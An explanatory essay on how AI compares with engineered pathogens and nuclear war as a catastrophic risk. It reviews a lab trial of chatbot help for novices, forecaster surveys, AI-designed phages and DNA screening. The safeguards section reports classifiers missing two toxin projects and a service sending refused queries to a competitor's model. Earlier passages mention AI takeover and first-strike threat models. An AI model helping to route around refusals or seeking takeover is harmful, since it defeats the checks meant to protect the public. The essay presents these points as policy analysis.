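Training advanced AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Governments could control these chips much as they control uranium to limit nuclear weapons, but so far they have done so inconsistently. The United States, for example, restricted chip exports to China and then loosened the restrictions several times.

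The bottleneck may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let developers build superintelligent systems on widely available hardware. Inspectors can estimate roughly how much damage missiles could do by counting them, but counting data centres reveals little about the systems inside, and existing tests of AI abilities are imprecise. A country could therefore misjudge its rival's strength, which Rendall and colleagues think would make war more likely.

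Once an AI system's weights are outside its developer's control, it looks more like a biological threat, because it can copy itself. It should be easier to contain than a virus in one respect, since a virus can reproduce in anyone it infects, while a large AI system needs powerful computers, whose owners can look for it. This advantage will shrink as ordinary computers improve or as AI systems need less computing power.

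The number of capable actors is harder to compare, because many people could misuse a system that only a few developers can afford to train. More developers would like to join those few. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build AI with general human abilities.

The three dangers differ most in how to defend against them. States never found a reliable shield against nuclear missiles, so they threaten to retaliate. That threat does little to deter a terrorist whom nobody can identify, and it is unclear what anyone could threaten an AI system with. Rendall and colleagues worry that people and a powerful AI system might each have reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

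Defences against disease work, but slowly. The first Covid-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was remarkably fast, but well over a million people had already died. Defenders against AI can use AI themselves, and several writers want developers to concentrate on systems that favour the defender. Nobody yet knows whether this would be enough.

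Rendall and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson from the nuclear age than Hendrycks does. They think decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence, which could still fail. Proposals to put advanced AI under an international agency resemble the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed. They think joint safety research is more likely to succeed, because countries can share the results without first agreeing to inspections or limits.

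### The price of restraint

Dangerous uses are harder to separate from civilian ones in biology and AI than in nuclear technology. A country can give up nuclear bombs and keep its reactors because civilian life doesn't require bombs, although an enrichment plant can supply both. Much biological research is dual-use, and a general-purpose AI system that can do a biologist's work can do it to help or to harm people.

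Ng replied to the extinction statement partly by listing AI's benefits, including better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods. These benefits do not make a loss of control any less likely, but they mean that every year of delay to prevent one would also harm people. Christopher Chyba gave a similar warning about precautions in biotechnology.

This helps explain why biologists could accept a short pause on gene splicing and give up on mirror bacteria. Similarly small sacrifices would do little to reduce the danger from AI, because the general ability that makes an advanced system valuable also makes it dangerous.

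Hendrycks and two co-authors, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a military rival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they fear that American talk of a race could start one.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle than rivalry. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Lazar and his colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems. They were right that few governments have asked voters, but people can fear a technology and still object to losing its benefits.

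### Has AI crowded out biosecurity?

Richards and colleagues also objected to the statement on practical grounds. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and scientists can study only so many dangers, so making extinction from AI a top priority could distract people from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They pointed out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on that danger because a strike is so unlikely.

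The asteroid example supports a more moderate conclusion than the one Richards and colleagues drew. Astronomers have spent modestly to find most of the very large asteroids that come near the Earth, and their search is a major reason to think a catastrophic strike is unlikely in the near future. Cheap research into an improbable danger can be worthwhile even when expensive defences are not. Richards and colleagues partly accept this, since they want some research on extinction from AI to continue.

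Someone can rank AI as the graver danger and still prefer to spend the next dollar on biosecurity, because the value of extra money also depends on neglectedness, meaning how little others already spend. Suppose that AI is twice as dangerous as engineered pathogens but already receives ten times as much safety funding, and that doubling the funding removes the same share of either danger. The benefit of a small extra sum is then proportional to the danger divided by existing spending, which is 2 ÷ 10 for AI and 1 ÷ 1 for pathogens. The next dollar would do five times as much good in biosecurity. If pathogens received ten times as much funding as AI instead, the next dollar would do twenty times as much good in AI safety.

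These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to assemble because the categories overlap. For example, money spent testing whether an AI system helps people make pathogens counts toward both. Total investment in AI is also the wrong figure to use, because nearly all of it goes toward building systems rather than making them safe, and little of it would otherwise have paid for vaccines or disease surveillance.

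Biosecurity and AI safety are most likely to compete where one organisation funds both. Open Philanthropy employed Snyder-Beattie to work on biosecurity and others to work on AI policy, and several of them signed the statement. A foundation like that can move money from one cause to the other. Governments usually fund biosecurity from health and defence budgets, so a new office for AI safety need not reduce that funding. Scientists' time may be scarcer than money, since a researcher who leaves biosecurity for AI is hard to replace quickly.

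Biosecurity seems to have stayed on the agenda since 2023. Scientists launched their campaign against mirror life, and the American government tightened its rules on dangerous experiments and on orders for synthetic DNA. Nobody can say what would have happened without the alarm about AI, but some of that alarm clearly helped biosecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, now treats AI as a reason to strengthen it.

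Both dangers can also get too little attention. When Schneier signed the statement, he thought society could surely put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". Three and a half years later, preparation for AI accidents remains patchy. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

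## The trial of AI help for laboratory novices

The idea that the most likely AI catastrophe is biological depends on AI giving practical skill to people who lack it. The first studies of this question were planning exercises. Researchers at RAND had 45 people of varying expertise plan a biological attack in teams. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which reviews such studies, points out that knowledge is only one part of what an attacker needs.

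By early 2025 language models did very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. But such tests didn't measure whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. That summer Active Site, an American non-profit, set out to find out.

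### Eight weeks in the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

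Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had safety training but no teacher or instructions for the tasks. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task, including a warm-up exercise and an additional measurement task.

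| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (additional) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the model group succeeded at growing cells significantly more often (80% against 63%). It also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

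The main result depends on very few people. If two more members of the model group had completed the core tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the trial was large enough to detect that gap. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

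Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

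### Why the models helped so little

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Much of the work involves tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to avoid contaminating them, which is probably easier to learn from a video than from text. The models also gave many wrong answers about assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes.

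Some people made poor use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The model group found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

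The trial partly supports sceptics such as Kathleen Vogel, who sat on its advisory board and had stressed in earlier work how much skill scientific papers leave out. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

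Success was also concentrated in a few people. If assembling DNA and producing the virus had been unrelated abilities, only about 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but at least 6.6% did. The most able would-be attackers are more dangerous than the average one, but a trial with nine successes can show little about how much AI helps unusually able people.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that could benefit from a reassuring result. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and report that the funders had no authority over the design.

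### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

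The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the results and 0.2% afterwards. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

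This response was reasonable because the trial's surprising result concerned only one question about novices, while the outbreak forecast also covered laboratory accidents, states and trained terrorists. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for an outbreak rose only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the total risk.

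The medians do not show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high.

### What a test score seemed to mean

Experts had given more alarming answers in an earlier survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

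o3 had already done this by April 2025, before the survey was published, although most participants had expected it to happen after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied the risk was now five times their starting estimate. Yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned later that year still gave a median of 0.3%.

Some of the experts may not have heard about the test result, but a better explanation is that they had imagined any model able to pass the test would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. The novices in Active Site's trial had access to o3, but it did not noticeably help them finish the core tasks.

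The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 1.5% for success on a written test. The ability to make a virus should be more worrying than a test score that only suggests that ability. The forecasters may have taken success on the test as a sign that AI could help experts too, but it is more likely that their figures are rough.

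The survey is more useful on safeguards, because it asked the same people about the same danger with and without them. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% in a scenario where AI companies protected their models against misuse, the most advanced models stayed on their developers' computers so that those protections would remain in force, and the law required DNA manufacturers to check their customers and orders. These safeguards would therefore remove almost nine tenths of the additional risk.

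### From novices' skill to the risk of an epidemic

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, has modelled how AI might affect bioterrorism. It estimates the yearly chance that an attack will cause an epidemic at 0.15% without substantial help from AI and 1.0% with it.

A simplified calculation with invented inputs shows what a rise of this size would involve. Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt once every 20 years on average, so there is a 5% chance of one in any year. The yearly risk is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds:

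- Without AI's help: 5% × 3% = 0.15%
- With AI's help: 5% × 20% = 1.0%

On these assumptions, AI would have to make each attempt almost seven times as likely to succeed. AI could also increase the number of attempts. If it doubled them, the chance of success would need to rise only to 10%.

A yearly risk of 0.15% adds up to about 1.5% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.0% to nearly 10%. If such an epidemic killed a million people, the increase would mean 8,500 more expected deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, which makes it hard to persuade a government to spend money on the problem.

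Active Site's results imply a much smaller increase for the models of mid-2025. If an attacker's chance of success grew in proportion to a novice's success at a typical task, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21% under the pooled estimate of 1.4, and to only about 0.39% at the top of the estimate's plausible range. But the link between the tasks and a real attack is a guess, and an attack has stages that the trial did not cover.

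### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. One of the study's senior authors, writing for METR, wants similar trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

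The trial may have understated how useful AI would be to a real attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models and could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for years. The work was also easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks without having to combine them into a complete project.

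The trial's biggest gap is that it covered only novices. A trained biologist already knows how to handle cells and can recognise bad advice, so the same model may help them more. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that trained biologists gain more from each new generation of models, and that people with moderate resources and skill are the main worry.

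Developers' own tests, published in system cards that describe each model's abilities and risks, suggest that models have improved a great deal since the trial. Hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model to have probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with a basic technical education produce known chemical or biological weapons, and found that it could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible", because it had restricted access to the model and added other safeguards.

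A company's assessment of its own model is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the company has a commercial interest in showing both that the model is capable and that it is safe to sell. But an admission that a product has probably crossed a danger threshold deserves to be taken seriously, because it brings the company restrictions and unwelcome attention.

### The viruses that AI designed

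Besides chatbots, scientists use specialised AI models in biology that learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used such a model to design the first complete viral genomes not found in nature, according to Georgetown University's *AI Can Now Bioengineer Viruses. Should We Let It?*. Weber's *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (2026) reports that they produced 16 new viruses.

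All 16 viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. Kovac explains in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the method could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but that some scientists fear its misuse.

The work shows that AI can design a small working genome, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could design a virus to cause a pandemic. Researchers can safely test bacteriophages on bacteria and discard the designs that fail. Nobody can find out how well a new virus spreads among people without infecting them, and the dispute over the bird flu experiments showed how uncertain animal tests are.

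Jason Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, takes a position between alarm and dismissal. He writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) that perhaps one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked as intended in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A laboratory that once had to make a thousand proteins to find one that worked may now need to make only two. Small teams can therefore attempt projects that were once feasible only for large ones.

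Kaelber thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the materials needed to make one. He also thinks slowing the development of chatbots would do less to prevent biological attacks than to prevent cyberattacks, because the most important tools for biological design are specialised.

The distinction between the two kinds of AI may not last, because general models can increasingly operate specialised software for their users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that do not show up when researchers test each part separately. Active Site's novices had to rely on general models that often got DNA sequences wrong, and better tools might correct that weakness.

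### Five cases at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic gave the first detailed public account by an AI company of possible biological misuse of its products. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They included plans for gain-of-function research on viruses and projects to redesign toxins, all by people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Several of the projects had state support.

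Those involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their research was dual-use, so its purpose was hard to judge. Anthropic compares the problem to the Soviet programme, in which most researchers did not know the real purpose of their work. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

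Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence of sustained interest in its models among scientists in such states, "not of the imminence of biological threats". That reading is fair, but outsiders cannot check it because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official who signed the 2023 extinction statement, reviewed the findings before publication. He called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

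None of the five cases involved a novice trying to start an epidemic. They looked much more like the state programmes of the twentieth century, whose scientists had training, colleagues and laboratories. Active Site's trial of novices therefore offers little reassurance about such cases, but the cases are also poor evidence that AI will turn ordinary people into bioterrorists.

National security specialists were already worried, mainly that AI would help less skilled people and states develop biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 of them, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The worry was widespread among these specialists, but "meaningfully" could mean anything from a slight increase to a tenfold one.

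### Safeguards on current models

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including the Claude Opus 4 that Active Site's novices used, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so since Claude Fable 5 it has restricted answers to a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones. A risk report from Anthropic also lists monitoring conversations afterward, rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses, and protecting a model's weights from theft.

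In the five cases, the classifiers blocked much of the research on known dangerous viruses, but the two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new molecules. A stricter filter would also have blocked people who were developing medicines. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked.

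This seems sensible, but a researcher at a famous university will probably get access more easily than an equally honest one at a small institute in a poor country. It also may not stop a state, which can give its scientists respectable credentials.

One company's safeguards also don't cover other companies' models. In one of the five cases, when Claude refused questions, a service sent them to a competitor's model. Scientists cited by Bettelheim and Owens say that developers of specialised biological models often release them without even basic safety tests. Thomas Inglesby, who helped to estimate the risk from bird flu laboratories, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for grave threats to national security.

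### The case that the danger is overstated

Claus Wilke, the virus designer who criticised Noah Smith's warnings, accepts that somebody may one day do harm with an AI-designed agent. In the essay that Belshaw quotes, he points out that a bomb can also kill hundreds of people, and asks whether a biological attack could kill millions. He is "quite confident" that nobody needs to worry about an attack on that scale for at least a few decades.

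His main reason, also cited by other sceptics, is the trade-off between killing and spreading. Seasonal flu infects the upper airways and spreads easily, while H5N1 bird flu tends to infect the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but less contagious. Epidemiologists have watched H5N1 for years, and it has not caused a pandemic. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina similarly compares Ebola, which can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, with measles, which is extremely contagious but kills few of its victims.

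Wilke also argues that AI cannot overcome this trade-off by reasoning alone. Scientists have not done the basic research on how to combine the worst features of different viruses, which would take long and expensive experiments. He considers the belief that AI could find the answer without them closer to religion than to science. Jetelina also expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, however much AI speeds up reading and planning.

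Wilke doubts that even a successfully designed virus could do more damage than Covid-19 did. He thinks a virus kills the most people overall at a fairly low level of deadliness. Covid-19 came close to that level, because many cases were mild enough to ignore and some people spread the virus without feeling ill. He adds that frightening stories attract readers, which gives writers a reason to exaggerate.

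The argument about missing experiments is the strongest part of this case. A model can learn only what its data contain. Most of Active Site's novices failed, which shows how much practical work remains even when the science is well established. The five cases at Anthropic do not contradict this argument, since they involved planning and design, and there is no public evidence that anyone produced a weapon.

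The trade-off is less reassuring, because it is only a tendency. Smallpox killed around three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries. HIV killed nearly everyone who went untreated, but took years to do so and reached every continent in the meantime. Jetelina herself says the trade-off is very hard, but not impossible, to get around.

Covid-19 is also a frightening upper limit, because its excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were about 150 times the threshold that the Forecasting Research Institute used. Wilke's case is therefore a much better argument against the risk of extinction than a reason to ignore AI-assisted epidemics. His other claim, that an attack of that size is decades away, depends on a forecast of AI progress, which experts have been poor at predicting. Kaelber agrees with Wilke about the limits of current tools but worries that such confidence will make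 governments complacent.

Wilke's argument also suggests that if AI lacks the data it would need to design a more dangerous virus, scientists can try to withhold such data as a precaution. Experts cited by Bettelheim and Owens warn against training models on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Restricting a few such datasets would not affect most biological research, although the data would also help predict natural outbreaks.

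### Checking orders for DNA

Somebody still has to make whatever a computer designs. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous microbes and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer used a chatbot, a specialised model or a book.

AI may weaken list-based DNA screening, because a newly designed sequence need not closely resemble anything on a list. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, expects such screening to miss these designs increasingly often. Its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposes standard screening software that itself uses AI. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience is more confident about screening for viruses than for single proteins. In the company's *Should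 we worry AI will create deadly bioweapons?*, he explains that screening works better with more information, and a whole genome provides a great deal. His company has an interest in people trusting screening, but his point is reasonable.

The larger weakness is that American screening rules cover only federally funded research. The Belfer Center warns that attackers can look for a supplier with weak checks as long as private companies face no binding rules. Voluntary screening also tends to penalise the companies that do it well, because they pay for checks that careless competitors skip. A law covering every supplier would remove that disadvantage within one country, but customers can order from abroad.

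Imperfect barriers can stop most attackers when combined. Suppose safeguards on AI models stop 80% of would-be attackers, and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest. Then 4% would get past both. The true share would probably be higher, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* adds outbreak surveillance as a further layer of defence.

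Kaelber and Wilke disagree about how worried people should be, but they largely agree about this last layer. Kaelber thinks the best defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. Wilke wants early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccine development, new antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. These measures would save lives even if no attack came. According to the Belfer Center, health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

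## Rankings of biological, nuclear and AI risk from 2008 to 2026

Five exercises since 2008 have produced figures that help compare the threats from engineered pathogens, AI and nuclear war over the rest of the century. AI ranks above engineered pathogens as a cause of human extinction in every exercise that gives figures for both. For disasters that most people would survive, AI's lead shrinks or disappears. The forecasters who put the chance of a man-made epidemic in 2028 at a fraction of 1% were answering a narrower question, about one danger in one year.

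### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford guessed, in an informal questionnaire, how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the medians. For a disaster that killed at least a million people, the median was 30% each for an engineered pandemic and nuclear war, and 10% for superintelligent AI. For human extinction, it was 5% for AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

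Respondents therefore ranked biology above AI for less severe disasters but below it for extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a million deaths shows how often they expected a disaster of each kind to end in extinction. The result is about 7% for engineered pandemics, 3% for nuclear war and 50% for AI. These ratios are only rough, because the medians for two questions can come from different people. Respondents also gave the same 5% chance to an AI disaster that killed a billion people and to one that killed everyone, as if they thought a system able to do the first would go on to do the second.

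The estimated probability for natural pandemics fell the most as severity increased, from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for human extinction. If Covid-19 had a natural origin, a natural pandemic has already killed more than a million people.

The wording of the questions slightly understated biological risk relative to nuclear and AI risk. Respondents estimated deaths from the "single biggest" engineered pandemic, but total deaths from all nuclear wars and from superintelligent AI. Three nuclear wars that killed 400,000 people each would therefore have counted as more than a million deaths, while three engineered pandemics of that size would not. This matters less for extinction, which can only happen once.

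Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They also warned of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind. People who choose to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe have probably thought about such events a good deal. Even so, nine years later Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest estimate of extinction risk from this questionnaire.

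### Toby Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, published his own estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. His definition of existential risk, like Bostrom's, includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

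Ord explained his 10% figure for AI in two steps. He took experts as a group to believe there was about an even chance that AI would be able to outdo people at almost every task within a century. If that happened, he thought nobody should be shocked if such systems took over the future, since researchers did not know how to give them human values. The 10% figure implies that he put the chance of a takeover, given such AI, at about one in five.

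Ord had no similar calculation for engineered pandemics. He relied on a general judgement of the evidence, including laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and the falling cost of biotechnology. His figure for natural pandemics had a firmer basis because people have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, but that record doesn't apply to engineered microbes.

He meant the figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Within that range, the true risk from engineered pandemics could be as high as 10% and the risk from AI as low as 3.3%, so he was less sure which was greater than his table might suggest. The risk from nuclear war would still be well below both. The figures also allow for the efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow, and he said they would have been substantially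 higher if he had assumed business as usual.

In a 2024 talk revisiting the book, Ord thought the risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen. He saw both good and bad news on pandemics and AI.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to improve on surveys and personal estimates through debate. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant dates it paid people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers.

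The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now mean over 800 million people. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

Participants in the tournament discussed AI and nuclear war but not biological risk, because funders worried that a debate about how a pathogen might kill everyone would create information hazards. Participants gave figures for biological risk only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that 14 experts on biological risk answered the first survey but only seven answered the second. Eight of the 14 were graduate students.

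The lack of debate may have mattered less than it seems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds even on the questions they did discuss. The small number of biologists is a more serious weakness.

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and a biological one at 1.8%. Natural disease accounted for a little over half of the biological figure. They ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, at 0.38%, followed by nuclear war at 0.074% and biological causes at 0.012%. These figures appear in an account of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

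Williams says that every group in the tournament, including each type of expert, thought biology less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The specialists' extinction figures do not quite fit this. According to a reader's comment beneath the institute's announcement, the seven biology experts put the chance of extinction from disease at 1.01%, while nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. However, each panel was judging its own subject, so the gap may reflect differences between the panels as much as differences between the risks.

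The written arguments on smaller biological disasters help explain why most participants ranked biology low. Many doubted that anyone would want a weapon they could not aim when bullets, poisons and nuclear bombs were available. Most teams also gave attacks a starting probability of zero, because no past attack had been large enough to count. The main exception was state attacks killing at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons in China.

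Forecasters had more evidence about natural disease. Teams estimated how often a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implied a yearly risk of about 0.3%, or at least 20% by 2100. Most forecasters then gave lower figures because medicine and public health have improved. This adjustment is sensible, but those improvements would help less against a pathogen designed to defeat existing vaccines and drugs.

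### How the order changes with severity

The table compares the three sets of figures. The specialists' row combines estimates from three panels, each judging its own subject, and the first figure in that row includes natural disease.

| Who gave the figures | Outcome | By | Engineered pathogens | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford respondents, 2008 | At least 1 million dead | 2100 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
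| Oxford respondents, 2008 | At least 1 billion dead | 2100 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Oxford respondents, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | 2120 | 3.3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 0.8% | 2.13% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
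| Specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1.01% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' figures follow a pattern similar to Oxford's. They considered AI less than three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. They also rated nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that one in 80 engineered-pathogen catastrophes would cause human extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in six AI catastrophes.

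This fits the main argument for ranking AI first, which is that a pathogen cannot plan to find the survivors. But some superforecasters doubted that AI would kill all the survivors either. They pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and thought an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

Ord and the superforecasters gave similar estimates for nuclear war, 0.1% and 0.074%. His estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pathogens, so they disagree most about biology, although AI gets more attention. Ord's wider definition explains some of the gap. He would count a pandemic that left five million survivors who never rebuilt civilisation as an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction in the tournament. Such cases seem unlikely to account for a factor of 330.

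A ranking by probability also differs from a ranking by funding priority. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. Nuclear war came first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion in a world spending nothing on any of these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time.

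### The Lancet Commission's top tier

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health sorted 17 threats into tiers. According to Dockrill, the commission rated two as having "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, "including using AI to create new bioweapons", and nuclear conflict followed by famine. It placed natural pandemics one tier down, among 15 major threats that also include obesity, smoking and air pollution.

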